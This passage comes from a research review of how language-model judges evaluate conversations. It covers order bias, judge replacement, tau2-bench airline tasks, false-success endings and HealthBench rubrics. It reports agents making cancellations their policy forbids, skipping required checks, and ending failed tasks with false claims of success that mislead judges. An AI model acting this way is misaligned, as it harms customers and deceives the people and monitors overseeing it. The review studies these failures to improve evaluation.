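The two measures give another reason to doubt that the inconsistency comes from a standard that shifts from pair to pair. Every pair with inconsistent verdicts needs at least one change, so instability alone accounts for 15 × 0.250 = 3.75 of Gemini-2.5-Pro's 4.08 order violations, and the share is similarly high for the other models in the table. That leaves very few violations that would require loops like the one in the example. Most of the measured inconsistency occurs when the judge sees the same two answers in a different order, which a shifting standard would explain only if the answer that comes first also helps to set the standard.

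### Finding a planted flaw in a longer conversation

The tests so far mostly concern single answers, but *RankJudge* (Tang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tests judges on longer conversations. GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of conversations between a user and an assistant about the same document, which was a machine-learning paper, a biomedical text or a company's annual report. In one conversation of each pair, the assistant makes a single mistake in one turn. The judge gets credit only if it correctly names the better conversation, the turn with the mistake and the type of mistake. It therefore gets no credit for just guessing the better conversation or for choosing it for the wrong reason.

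The assistant can make seven types of mistake. It might contradict itself, evade the question, give an answer that is hard to find in a confused reply, invent an answer, forget an earlier instruction, refuse needlessly, or guess what an ambiguous question means instead of asking. In the better conversation, the assistant faces the same difficulty but responds well. For example, if the user in the flawed conversation asks something that the document can't answer, the user in the better one does too, but the assistant admits that it doesn't know. A judge therefore can't find the flaw just by looking for an awkward question.

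Tang and colleagues rated 21 judges and all the conversation pairs on a single Elo scale. A judge beats a pair by getting all three parts right, and a judge rated 400 points above a pair has ten-to-one odds of doing so. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first with 1959, GPT-5.5 had 1867, Claude Opus 4.7 had 1510, and the small open model gpt-oss-20b came last with 762. Pairs in which the assistant should have asked for clarification were the hardest, with a median rating of 1525. Against a pair with that rating, the Elo formula gives Gemini 3.1 Pro a 92% chance of success, Claude Opus 4.7 48% and gpt-oss-20b 1%. Needless refusals and invented answers were the easiest to catch, with a median of 849, because refusals stand out and a judge can check an invented answer against the document.

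Missing clarifications are understandably hard to catch, because the judge has to notice that the user's words had more than one reading. But some of the difficulty may come from doubtful labels. The researchers checked 120 pairs by hand and found 17 with ambiguous or wrong labels, including 11 that involved missing clarifications. The published test leaves these out, along with the 5% of pairs that judges found hardest.

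GPT-5.5 also checked the finished conversations, and it rejected 130 of the 174 pairs that were supposed to contain a muddled answer, mostly because the answer was too clear. The final 652 pairs include only 30 with muddled answers, compared with 140 with needless refusals. The test therefore contains mostly mistakes that are easy to define, and its scores probably overstate how well a judge would assess tone and emphasis in real use.

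Weak judges tended to use the label "evasion" for any mistake they couldn't classify. The worst of them used it 42 percentage points too often. Better instructions did not make up for a weaker judge. Claude Opus 4.7 was less accurate with each of four revised prompts than its predecessor, Opus 4.6, was with the original prompt.

RankJudge also supplies some of the evidence on self-preference that was missing in 2023. When the conversations were written by Claude Opus 4.7 instead of GPT-5.5, Claude rose from 11th place to third as a judge and GPT-5.5 fell from second to seventh, while the order of the other 19 judges hardly changed. Tang and colleagues call this self-preference, but it seems more likely that a model is better at spotting mistakes it planted itself, because both conversations in a pair come from the same model and the judge is not choosing its own text over someone else's.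 In either case, the remedy is to use a judge that did not write the conversations.

### Replacing the judge

Developers often replace an old judge with a newer one and compare the new scores with the old ones. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, point out that an assistant's score can then change even if its replies have not. The new judge may be more accurate or biased in a different way, or the program that reads its verdicts may handle them differently.

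One study tested two series of judges on four sets of human-labelled examples. The judges were four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, from 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and four successive releases of MiniMax's M2. The gain from one model to the next was statistically reliable only between the two smallest Qwen3 models, and on just two of the sets. On LLMBar, a set of deliberately misleading comparisons, the smallest was 46% accurate and the second smallest 62%. No MiniMax release differed from the one before by more than 2.2 points on the pairwise sets.

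The best judge also depended on the examples. GLM-5.1 led on LLMBar with 90%, MiniMax-M2.7 on the broader PandaLM set with 86%, and mimo-v2-pro on a sample of Chatbot Arena votes with 74%. The largest Qwen3 model did no better than the smallest on PandaLM (77% against 78%). The judge that does best on misleading comparisons may therefore not be the best choice for ordinary preferences.

Stronger judges had weaker biases, but the biases did not disappear. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32% of the smallest Qwen3's verdicts on LLMBar and 12% to 15% of the MiniMax models' verdicts, while verbosity bias fell from 55% to about 13%.

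Many developers hope to average out such errors with a jury, which takes the majority vote of several judgments. This works when jurors make different mistakes, but repeated judgments by one model mostly repeat its mistakes. For the Qwen3 judges on LLMBar, the correlation between jurors' errors was 0.94 or higher, and taking five votes instead of one raised the smallest model's accuracy only from 46% to 48%. Juries of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors had been independent. Feng and colleagues got slightly better results from panels of three different models, which were 2% to 15% less inconsistent than their best member.

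Yang and colleagues also had pairs of judges debate. When the smallest Qwen3 debated a much stronger model, its accuracy rose by around 30 points between the first round and the final verdict. However, their program recorded "A" whenever it could not read a judge's first verdict, and it did not log how often this happened. Some of the gain may therefore come from this default rather than the debate. They recommend that anyone who publishes a judge's scores report how many verdicts were readable, how often swapping and padding change them, and how strongly jurors' errors are correlated.

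### Visible faults and known outcomes

A judge did much better in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026), which tested whether assistants need to see their own earlier replies. Four models answered later turns of 350 real conversations with the full history, and again with parts of it removed. GPT-5 then read the conversation, compared the two answers and chose a winner or declared a tie. One of the researchers judged 80 of the same comparisons and agreed with GPT-5 on quality in 74 (92.5%) and on staying on topic in 75 (93.75%).

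Ties count here, so the comparable figure from 2023 is 66%, not 85%. Only one person did the checking, so nobody knows how often two people would have agreed. With 80 cases, the true rate for quality could plausibly be from about 85% to 96%.

The reasons GPT-5 gave help explain the high agreement. It marked answers down for claiming 348 terabytes of storage where the correct figure was about 148, for faulty code, for stopping mid-sentence and for ignoring a request to reply only in a particular data format. A careful reader can find such faults in the text without knowing anything more about the user. The smaller models made many of these mistakes, so one answer was often clearly worse.

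High agreement left open how much of the conversation a judge should read. When GPT-5 saw the whole conversation, it rated answers written without the assistant's earlier replies as somewhat worse than answers written with them. When it saw only the user's messages, it often rated the two kinds about equal. Huang and colleagues hid the earlier replies from the judge in case they distracted it as well as the assistant, but a judge that can't see those replies may miss that an answer contradicts them.

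In *SIT-Eval*, Mussabayev, Zavertyaev and colleagues (2026) tested their judge before using it, rather than checking a sample afterwards. They studied mathematics tutoring, using twelve rules for what a tutor should do in a given situation. For example, if a student asks "Can you just tell me the answer?", the tutor must not solve the problem. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 500 conversations, with instructions for the tutor to follow the rules in half of its replies and break them in the other half, so the right verdicts were known in advance. Three experts checked 100 of the conversations and found problems with fewer than 1% of the items.

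The judge, also Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right in 2,655 of 3,145 cases, or 84.4%. Its accuracy was 100% on a rule about emotional intelligence, 77% on not giving away information and 72% on explaining and adapting. It tended to be too strict, with more than two false fails for every false pass.

Such figures help developers interpret the judge's later scores. Suppose a judge wrongly fails 20% of good replies and wrongly passes 10% of bad ones. A tutor that follows a rule 70% of the time will then score 0.7 × 80% + 0.3 × 10% = 59%, and a developer who knows both error rates can work backwards from 59% to 70%. This correction is valid only if the judge has the same error rates on the new tutors as in calibration. That is uncertain here because the same model wrote and judged the test conversations, and RankJudge suggests that this gives a judge an advantage. When Mussabayev and colleagues had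 a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, re-judge the two best tutors, Claude still led Gemini 2.5 Pro by 84.3% to 79.0%. This makes favouritism a less likely explanation for Claude's lead, but it doesn't show how accurate either judge is on real tutors.

The strength of the judge only partly explains the difference between these settings and the failures. GPT-5 agreed with a researcher on more than 90% of comparisons, but GPT-5-Chat, a model of the same generation, was inconsistent on 44% of close pairs. The easier comparisons involved larger differences in quality and faults visible in the text. In tutoring, the rules were also fixed before the judge saw any reply, as they are when doctors write rubrics for health conversations. The judge's verdicts could be checked against known answers, just as a database record can show whether a customer-service agent changed the right booking.

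SIT-Eval also assumes that the conversation contains enough to decide whether the tutor followed a rule. This is reasonable for a rule against giving away the answer, but much less so for a choice between two sympathetic replies to a friend.

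## Customer-service conversations that have a correct outcome

Some conversations can go many ways but have only one correct outcome. If an airline's policy forbids cancelling a reservation, the reservation should still exist when the conversation ends, however the agent words the refusal. A program can check this in the airline's database without reading the conversation. Researchers can then compare the program's result with the verdict of a language model judge that reads the transcript, and see what the judge misses.

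### How tau2-bench checks a conversation

*τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025), usually written tau2-bench, is a test of this kind. In the airline part, a language model acts as the customer-service agent. It has six tools for searching a database of 500 customers, 300 flights and 2,000 reservations, and six for changing it. A policy document sets out which changes are allowed. Another language model plays the customer, following instructions that the agent can't see.

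In one task, the customer wants to rebook a flight taken earlier in the month but doesn't know the flight number. The customer would like to bring a second passenger, but only if the total is $500 or less, and will pay only with a travel certificate. The simulated customer reveals such details gradually, so the agent has to ask for them.

At the end of the conversation, a program compares the database with the state that the correct actions would have produced. Some tasks add other criteria, such as whether the agent told the customer a particular fact. Two agents can word their replies differently and both pass.

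In many of the tasks, the customer asks for something the policy forbids. According to *PolicyGuard* (2026), the agent should refuse the request in 24 of the 50 airline tasks and change something in the other 26. The tools often don't enforce the policy. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) describes an airline cancellation tool that checks only whether the reservation exists. A forbidden cancellation can therefore go through without an error message that might alert the agent or a judge. A retail tool, by contrast, may return an error if an order is no longer pending.

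Barres and colleagues reported that annotators found mistakes by the simulated customer in 47 of 100 airline conversations. In 13 of those 47, the mistake made it impossible for the agent to complete the task. The database check would count these as the agent's failures.

### A forbidden cancellation and four evaluators

In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) used tau2-bench to test whether a judge can replace the database check. Two agents, GPT-4.1 and the smaller GPT-4.1-mini, attempted 50 airline and 40 retail tasks three times in each of four setups, for a total of 2,160 conversations. The setups differed in their safeguards against forbidden changes, but none of the safeguards significantly reduced those changes.

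In one conversation, a customer asks an airline agent to cancel a reservation. The policy allows this only under certain conditions, and nothing in the conversation shows that any of them is met. The agent should refuse, but it cancels the reservation, and the conversation ends politely.

The database check fails this conversation because the reservation should still exist. The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, passes it. The judge is given the messages, the tool calls and their results, which show that the agent cancelled the reservation. But it doesn't have the policy, so the agent appears to have served the customer well by cancelling as asked.

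To test whether the missing policy was the problem, Im gave the same model the policy document. This judge also passed every conversation of this kind that people later labelled. A judge that has read the policy must still notice that the agent never established whether the policy's conditions were met. Judges in RankJudge had similar trouble noticing missing clarifying questions.

The remaining evaluator is a rule that uses no language model. It compares whether the task calls for a database change, according to the benchmark's answer key, with whether the agent made one, according to the log of tool calls.

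| | Agent made a change | Agent made no change |
|---|---|---|
| Task calls for a change | Correct action | Missed action |
| Task calls for no change | Premature commitment | Correct refusal |

The rule labels the cancellation a premature commitment, which counts as a failure. In the setup without safeguards, such changes occurred in 58 of 300 airline conversations (19.3%) but only 2 of 240 retail conversations (0.8%). Im suggests the retail rate is lower because few retail tasks call for a refusal.

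### Why repeating a verdict is not enough

The judge graded every conversation twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time. It agreed with the database check on only 56.2% of conversations. Im's figures give these counts:

| | Judge: pass | Judge: fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database check: pass | 1,136 | 17 | 1,153 |
| Database check: fail | 929 | 78 | 1,007 |
| Total | 2,065 | 95 | 2,160 |

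The judge passed 92.3% of the conversations that the database check failed. A judge that passed everything would have agreed with the database check 53.4% of the time, only slightly less often than this one did. Cohen's kappa for the table is 0.07, barely above chance.

The judge's 98.2% consistency also says little about whether its verdicts were correct, because it came largely from passing nearly every conversation. Two sets of verdicts that each passed 95% of conversations at random would agree about 90% of the time.

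### Comparing the evaluators with people

The database check could be wrong, so Im and a colleague each labelled 120 of the conversations without seeing the answer key or the evaluators' verdicts. They judged whether the agent handled the request correctly (task), complied with the policy (policy), and was right to make or withhold a change (commitment). The table shows how often each evaluator matched the pair's final labels, weighted to represent all 2,160 conversations.

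| Evaluator | Task | Policy | Commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Database check | 81.8% | 65.3% | 75.8% |
| Two-fact rule | 76.6% | 59.5% | 70.8% |
| Judge with the policy | 62.2% | 67.1% | 60.0% |
| Judge | 58.4% | 67.2% | 57.5% |
| Passing everything | 56.8% | 68.8% | 55.6% |

On the task question, the judge agreed with the annotators less than two percentage points more often than it would have by passing every conversation. Im reports a false-pass rate of 39.9% and a false-fail rate of 1.8%, both as percentages of all conversations. The 39.9% therefore understates how often the judge missed a failure. The annotators failed about 43% of conversations on this question, and the judge passed roughly 92% of those.

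In 11 of the 120 conversations, the agent made a change that the task didn't call for, and the annotators agreed that the change was wrong. The judge passed all 11, whether or not it was given the policy. These judges read shortened transcripts, which might have hidden the evidence, so a second test used full transcripts and added two stronger models, GPT-4.1 and the newer reasoning model GPT-5.6 Sol. The last column of the next table covers the 55 conversations that the annotators considered correct on all three questions.

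| Evaluator | Forbidden changes passed (of 11) | Correct conversations failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with the policy | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1 with the policy | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 | 11 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with the policy | 0 | 40 |
| Two-fact rule | 0 | 2 |
| Database check | 0 | 9 |

GPT-5.6 Sol was clearly the best judge without the policy, agreeing with people on 73.7% of task labels. When given the policy, it caught every forbidden change but also marked most of the correct conversations as failures, and its agreement on task labels fell to 58.0%. The policy made it stricter but no better at telling good conversations from bad ones.

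### How far the result can be trusted

The two-fact rule's perfect score on the 11 forbidden changes was guaranteed. The rule detects changes that the answer key didn't call for, and Im selected those cases partly because the agent had made one. A fairer test is the 53 conversations in which the annotators considered the agent's decision about a change wrong for any reason. The rule caught 24 of them, compared with 40 for the database check, 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol without the policy and 8 for the main judge. In most of the cases the rule missed, the agent made a change that was needed, but with the wrong content or at the wrong time. GPT-5.6 Sol caught more of the bad decisions than the rule did, but it also failed more of the good conversations.

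The rule also needs part of the answer key. Im proposes that companies specify in advance, for each type of request, whether it should lead to a change. That would not work for cancellations, because the policy allows the same request for one reservation and forbids it for another. A program would have to apply the policy to each reservation. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) tests this approach on the airline tasks, using a program that checks rules against the database before each change. In 100 conversations, the program refused 33 attempted changes, including 14 ineligible cancellations, and the share of tasks completed correctly rose by 15 percentage points. The rules blocked none of the 49 changes that correct solutions require.

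The main judge was a small model, and its near-total leniency doesn't show that judges in general are lenient. On the task question, GPT-5.6 Sol wrongly passed 13.1% of conversations and wrongly failed 13.2%. It graded only the 120 labelled conversations, though, and with 6 misses out of 11 forbidden changes, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about a quarter to four-fifths. All of the judges also came from one company.

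The human labels have weaknesses too. One annotator was Im, who designed the study, and the other worked at the same company. Before discussing their labels, they agreed on 84.2% of the task labels (kappa 0.69) and 75.0% of the commitment labels (0.48), but only 65.0% of the policy labels (0.32). They then decided to judge policy compliance by the final state of the conversation and redid the policy labels. Agreement rose to 74.2%, but kappa fell to 0.31 because both now answered "compliant" more often. They settled the remaining disagreements by discussion, and the main comparisons on task and commitment held when Im left out the labels settled this way. On policy, no evaluator did better than marking every conversation compliant, and the labels are too uncertain to rank the evaluators.

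The database check matched the final task labels on 81.8% of conversations, close to the 84.2% on which the annotators initially agreed with each other. It is a much better guide than the main judge, but it marked as failures about a fifth of the conversations that people passed on the task question (11.2% of all conversations). The simulated customer's mistakes could explain some of these disagreements, since a person can see that the agent did everything possible with what the customer said.

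### Confident endings

Agents often announce success when they have failed, which may be one reason judges are lenient. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) analysed 9,876 tau2-bench transcripts from eight models, all newer than the agents in Im's study. The agents failed 1,730 of the tasks, and in 616 of these failures (36%) the last message reported success, as in "your refund has been processed". Advani calls this false success. The forbidden cancellation would also count if the agent ended by confirming it, even though the reservation really was cancelled.

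Five judges graded a sample of 295 transcripts. Advani measured how well they separated false successes from real ones using AUROC, the chance that a judge rates a randomly chosen false success as more likely to be a failure than a randomly chosen real success. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best result, 0.64, when Advani removed the agent's last message. It scored 0.58 with the message included. Even when the prompt contained the list of correct actions, it reached only 0.63, so missing information can't fully explain the low scores.

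The judges were much more likely to call a task complete if the agent's last message claimed success than if it admitted failure. That comparison proves little by itself, because an admission of failure is good evidence of failure. But a small experiment showed that a false claim of success can mislead a judge. GPT-4o rewrote the last messages of failed conversations to claim success and changed nothing else. As judges, GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each changed their verdict in only 11 of the 45 cases where the original message had openly admitted failure.

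Advani also trained a simple program to recognise false success from the words and word pairs in a transcript. On new tasks its AUROC was 0.83. If people could review only 10% of conversations, the program's selection would include 72% of the false successes, compared with 13% for the best judge's selection. However, half of the conversations the program flagged were false alarms. Its AUROC also fell to about 0.67, close to the best judge's score, when Advani trained it on airline conversations and tested it on retail ones, or the reverse. The program seems to have learned how false success sounds in one kind of business, and it cannot check what the agent did.

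False success made up 3% of failures in the telecom part of the benchmark, compared with 45% in the airline part. This may be because the simulated telecom customer can check the phone and report that it still has no signal. Advani treats this explanation as a hypothesis, since telecom is the only part of the benchmark where the customer can make such a check.

These newer agents passed the database check in 82% of conversations, so raw agreement would overstate a lenient judge's ability even more than it did in Im's study.

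### When the database is right by luck

A conversation can also pass the database check even though the agent skipped a necessary step. *Near-Miss* (Rabinovich, Boaz and colleagues, 2026) gives another cancellation as an example. The airline's policy allows cancellation within 24 hours of booking, and a customer says they made the reservation that morning. The agent cancels it without checking the booking date. The customer is right, so the database ends up correct, but if they had misremembered, the agent would have made a cancellation that the policy forbids.

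To find such near-misses, Rabinovich and colleagues had a language model turn the policy into code that specifies which information the agent needs before each kind of change. A program then searched the transcript for an earlier lookup of that information. The researchers tested six agents in 200 conversations each and found near-misses in 8% to 17% of the conversations in which an agent changed the database. The most common omission was failing to check that a flight was available before moving a customer to it.

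A language model wrote the search program, and quality varied between versions. On about 400 conversations that one of the researchers had labelled, the version by Claude Sonnet 4 made no mistakes. The version by GPT-5.1-Codex found every near-miss, but most of its alarms were false.

*PolicyGuide* (2026) applied the measure to individual changes. In conversations that passed the benchmark, a standard agent made 25.4% of its airline changes and 47.6% of its retail changes without a required lookup.

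These omissions may partly explain why GPT-5.6 Sol marked so many correct conversations as failures once it had the policy. Im's annotators judged compliance by the final state, whereas a judge that reads the policy literally could fail an agent for skipping a step. Some of the 40 apparent false fails might be real breaches of procedure. Those verdicts count as errors only if the verifier is meant to check the outcome rather than how the agent reached it.

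### Checking whether a premise still stands

Most conversations have no database to compare, but a rule can still check parts of them. *Grounded Continuation* (He, Hu and colleagues, 2026) checks whether a reply relies on something the speakers have since withdrawn.

A language model called the Interpreter reads each message and assigns it one or more of eight operations. A speaker can make an observation, propose a hypothesis, support it, undermine it, withdraw it, introduce something new, ask a question or settle one. A program uses these labels to keep a map of the conversation. The map records which other claims each claim rests on and whether the claim is active, weakened, abandoned or resolved.

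To check a new reply, the program starts from the record of the reply's claim and follows the links to everything it rests on, directly or indirectly. The reply passes only if every claim in this chain, including its own, is active or resolved. This step needs no language model and always gives the same verdict for the same map. Its running time grows at most linearly with the size of the map.

In a scripted example, a team chooses software for shared editing based on three assumptions, including that nobody has confirmed a need for long-running documents. When that assumption changes, the program flags the choice of software for review. It doesn't flag an earlier decision about access control, which didn't depend on the assumption.

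He et al. mainly tested whether the map helps models answer questions. One benchmark presents a long series of facts and later replaces 35% to 40% of them. Five models answered using either passages retrieved by search, which could include outdated facts, or the current facts in the map. With the map, accuracy rose from 46–95% to 94–98% on questions about a single fact, and from 4–13% to 64–74% on questions that required linking several facts. This map used updates that the benchmark supplied in structured form. When GPT-4o built the map from the text instead, accuracy changed by no more than 1.5 points for the three models tested on the shorter series.

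The benefit was smaller in long open-ended conversations. On questions whose evidence included a premise that someone later revised, models using the map scored 0.249 on average, compared with 0.202 for models using search. When no premise had been revised, models using the map scored 0.347 and models using search scored 0.353. The map therefore helped on the questions it should help with, but most answers were still poor, and a language-model judge did the scoring.

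None of these results shows how often the check would catch a bad reply in a real conversation. The closest test used 64 cases in which the links between the steps of an argument were already known. In all 64, the program found exactly the steps that depended on a withdrawn step. But following correct links is bound to give the correct answer, and GPT-4o also got all 64 right when it saw only the relevant chain of steps. It got 61 right from a much longer text. In these cases, the program's advantage was speed and predictability more than accuracy.

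The Interpreter is less reliable than the rule. In a scripted 13-turn conversation between engineers, Claude Sonnet 4, the best of four models at assigning the operations, labelled 63% of turns entirely correctly. The figure was 30% on the four turns where the status of a claim or the range of topics changed. If the Interpreter misses that a claim was withdrawn, the program will treat the claim as still standing. The check also assumes that the reply is linked to the right record.

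Even with a perfect map, the program doesn't check whether a premise is true. An airline agent that takes the customer's word for the booking date would pass, because the program accepts the customer's claim until someone in the conversation withdraws it. A reply to the friend who lost a job could be based entirely on what the friend has said and still be hurtful.

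## Grading health conversations with doctors' rubrics

When no database records the right outcome of a conversation, experts can instead write a rubric for that conversation, listing what a good reply should include and avoid. OpenAI released the best-known test of this kind, HealthBench, in May 2025. Medicine suits the method because doctors can often say in advance what a reply must include, even if they can't predict its wording.

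### How HealthBench scores a reply

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations, each ending with a user message for the model under test to answer. Language models generated most of them from situations that physicians listed, according to *Medmarks* (2026). Others came from physicians' attempts to make models fail and from common health searches. A group of 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria, and *ClinConsensus* (2026) reports a median of 11 per conversation.

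Each criterion describes something a reply might do and carries between −10 and 10 points. Desirable content earns points, while errors and dangerous advice lose them. The judge, GPT-4.1, reads the conversation, the reply and a single criterion, and marks the criterion as met or not met. Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026), in *JHealthBench-L*, give the formula for one conversation:

score = points of all criteria met / sum of the positive points available

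A model's overall score is its average over all the conversations, or 0 if the average is negative.

In an invented case in the same format, a user writes, "My dad is 68 and his chest has felt tight for half an hour. Should I drive him to hospital?" Reply A says that this could be a heart attack and that the user should call an ambulance now instead of driving. Reply B suggests that the father rest for an hour. It says that if the pain is still there after that, the user should call an ambulance instead of driving, and have a list of his medicines and allergies ready.

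| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tells the user to call an ambulance now | +9 | Met | Not met |
| Advises against driving him | +5 | Met | Met |
| Mentions having his medicines and allergies to hand | +4 | Not met | Met |
| Uses plain language | +2 | Met | Met |
| Suggests waiting to see if the pain passes | −8 | Not met | Met |
| Total | | 16 | 3 |

The positive points add up to 20, so reply A scores 16/20 = 0.80 and reply B scores 3/20 = 0.15. Reply B meets more criteria but scores lower because of how they are weighted. A reply that only suggested waiting, in plain language, would score −6/20 = −0.30.

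### How far judges and physicians agree

OpenAI compared GPT-4.1 with physicians on 34 criteria that apply to many conversations, such as whether a reply refers an emergency correctly. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reanalysed the data, which cover 29,511 pairs of a reply and a criterion. Two to five physicians marked each pair, and they disagreed on 22.5% of the pairs.

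The measure of agreement is macro-F1. It uses the same F1 as ROUGE-L, but counts correct and incorrect labels instead of words. For each label:

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met", so the rarer label counts as much as the common one. Physicians marked 77% of the items as met, so a judge that always answered "met" would agree with them 77% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.44.

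GPT-4.1 scored 0.709. *MeditronFO* (2026) tested a newer judge, Gemma-4-31B, on the same data and got 0.698, compared with 0.672 for physicians measured against one another. The judges therefore do about as well as physicians here, but that is a low standard. After correcting for chance agreement, disagreement on 22.5% of items corresponds to a kappa of a little under 0.4.

Borgohain and Mariathas looked for the source of the disagreement but couldn't explain most of it. Some physicians are stricter than others, but this accounts for only 2.4% of the variation in labels. *ExecRubrics* (2026) warns that raters interpret vague criteria inconsistently, yet the wording of the criteria explained only about 1% of the disagreement in HealthBench. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference.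 This suggests that some of the disagreement is part of what Majumdar calls the resolvable gap, which more information could close, though missing context explained only about 3% of the variation.

The 34 general criteria are also a narrow test, since most of HealthBench's criteria are specific to one conversation. Hisada and colleagues checked conversation-specific criteria when they adapted 79 of the conversations for Japan. Pairs of physicians agreed on 75.6% of 911 items, with a kappa of 0.51. The researchers then settled the disagreements and compared nine judge configurations with the final labels. The best was Qwen3.8-27B, a fairly small open model, with a kappa of 0.70. Its higher kappa doesn't show that it grades better than a physician, because it was compared with the settled labels, while each physician was compared with one colleague before disagreements were settled.

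Replacing the judge changes the scores here too. *MeditronFO* regraded the model gpt-oss-120b on HealthBench's general criteria with a different judge, and the score was 6.4 points lower than the one OpenAI had published using GPT-4.1.

### Narrower questions

A judge agrees with people much more often when it has to answer a narrow question about the text. *MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) contains 273 conversations of up to ten turns, each ending with a request that models often get wrong. In one, a user who wants to take their girlfriend to dinner mentions that she has a nut allergy, and later asks for dessert recipes to make for her at home.

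Judges given the whole conversation and general instructions on what counts as a pass agreed with human raters on 37% of replies. The people who had edited the conversations then wrote a yes-or-no question for each one, such as whether any of the suggested recipes contains nuts. With these questions, agreement rose to 94%.

The first figure, 37% agreement, is worse than tossing a coin would give. The human raters failed about 77% of the replies, so a judge that failed every reply would have agreed with them about 77% of the time. For agreement to be as low as 37%, the judges must have wrongly passed at least 40% of all replies. The second figure is good even allowing for the uneven labels, because it corresponds to a kappa of roughly 0.83.

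But the judge also had a much easier job. The person who wrote the question had already remembered the allergy and realised that it mattered for dessert, so the judge didn't have to do either, or even see the conversation. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues also excluded conversations if the question was too hard for a judge, which helps to keep agreement high. And a single question leaves the rest of the reply unchecked, so a reply with no recipes at all would pass because it contains no nuts.

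A later test of spoken conversation, *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025), found similarly high agreement. Six judges marked criteria on 1,712 items, and their kappas with human graders ranged from 0.77 to 0.87.

Agreement was higher still in *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), which gave agents file-based jobs such as repairing a faulty bibliography. The judge, GPT-5.5, inspected the finished files and the record of what the agent had done. On 50 tasks by one agent, Claude Opus 4.8, it matched human judgments on about 96% of 941 itemised decisions, with a kappa of about 0.90. Two runs of the judge disagreed with each other almost as often as either disagreed with the human labels. However, these tasks were not conversations, and checks such as whether a report contains a required table don't depend on how anyone feels.

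Even here, small differences between judges can add up. When Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged the same work, the average share of completion criteria that Opus 4.8 met fell only from 82% to 78%, but the share of tasks on which it met all of them fell from 52% to 30%, because a single "not met" fails a task. Both judges ranked the three agents in the same order.

### What the writer of a rubric has to foresee

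A fixed rubric helps a judge apply the same standard to every reply, but whoever writes the rubric has to make the hardest decisions. In a chest pain example from Hisada and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 told a user in Japan to call 119, the Japanese ambulance number, and not to drive. The reply scored 0.51 on a direct translation of the original rubric and 0.84 on the rubric that physicians had adapted for Japan.

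The conversation came from Brazil, and the original rubric gave nine points for naming a Brazilian emergency number. It also penalised replies that didn't mention taking aspirin. The researchers collected 54 replies from 18 models. None met the emergency-number criterion in the translated version, but 48 met it in the adapted version. A more accurate judge would not have helped, because the replies failed the translated criterion as written.

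Some of the original criteria were wrong. One deducted eight points for sound first-aid advice, and one rubric both awarded seven points and deducted ten for advice to stop a medicine. Hisada and colleagues suggest that several physicians had written criteria without reconciling them. Even so, the translated and the adapted rubrics ranked the 18 models similarly (a Kendall correlation of 0.82, where 1 means the same order). A ranking can therefore look stable even when many of the individual verdicts behind it are mistaken.

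Unforeseen mistakes are as much of a problem as unforeseen good replies. In *When Rubrics Fail*, Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) planted single medical errors in otherwise unchanged replies to questions from HealthBench and two similar tests. Clinicians reviewed 117 pairs of replies and judged in 80% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The rubric scores often stayed the same. In one example, a reply recommending a hundred times the safe dose scored about as well as the correct one. Reply A above would still score 0.80 if it recommended a hundredfold dose of aspirin, because none of the five criteria mentions a dose.

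Criteria that check particular facts catch more of these errors. In a separate experiment, Farrow and colleagues compared scores for correct and incorrect answers to the same medical questions. When they removed the fact-checking criteria, the share of tied scores on the hardest pairs rose from 3.6% to 39%. Adding criteria for known types of error also helped, but someone has to think of the error first. Checking replies against retrieved medical sources caught some errors that the rubrics missed, but it also flagged problems in the original replies.

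Tone and timing are harder still to put in a list. Of the 1,022 criteria in the Japanese version of HealthBench, 743 concern accuracy or completeness and only 75 concern communication. The model that communicates best can therefore come well below first place, as these late-2026 scores show:

| Model | Overall | Accuracy | Context awareness | Communication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.627 | 0.694 | 0.610 | 0.664 |
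| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.613 | 0.659 | 0.557 | 0.694 |
| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.574 | 0.654 | 0.674 | 0.765 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 0.498 | 0.577 | 0.519 | 0.835 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.490 | 0.594 | 0.383 | 0.749 |

GPT-6-Luna had the highest communication score of the 18 models but ranked fifth overall. These scores aren't comparable with those on the original HealthBench because the criteria and the judge are both different.

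More communication criteria would only partly solve the problem. A rubric for the friend who lost a job might include "expresses sympathy" and "offers practical help". A reply could meet both by listing six vacancies and adding "sorry to hear that" at the end. The rubric's writer could require the sympathy to come first, but that would be wrong for a friend who hated the job. Each correction that makes the rubric fit one imagined friend better makes it less suitable for others.

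Newer medical tests address some of the weaknesses. *HealthBench Professional*, from April 2026, uses conversations between physicians and ChatGPT about clinical work, and at least three physicians settle each rubric. *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese test, has 30 criteria per case and gives no credit to a reply that meets fewer than a minimum number, so a reply can't get a respectable score from a few easy points. Both still depend on physicians to anticipate what a good reply might contain.

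### Rubrics as training rewards

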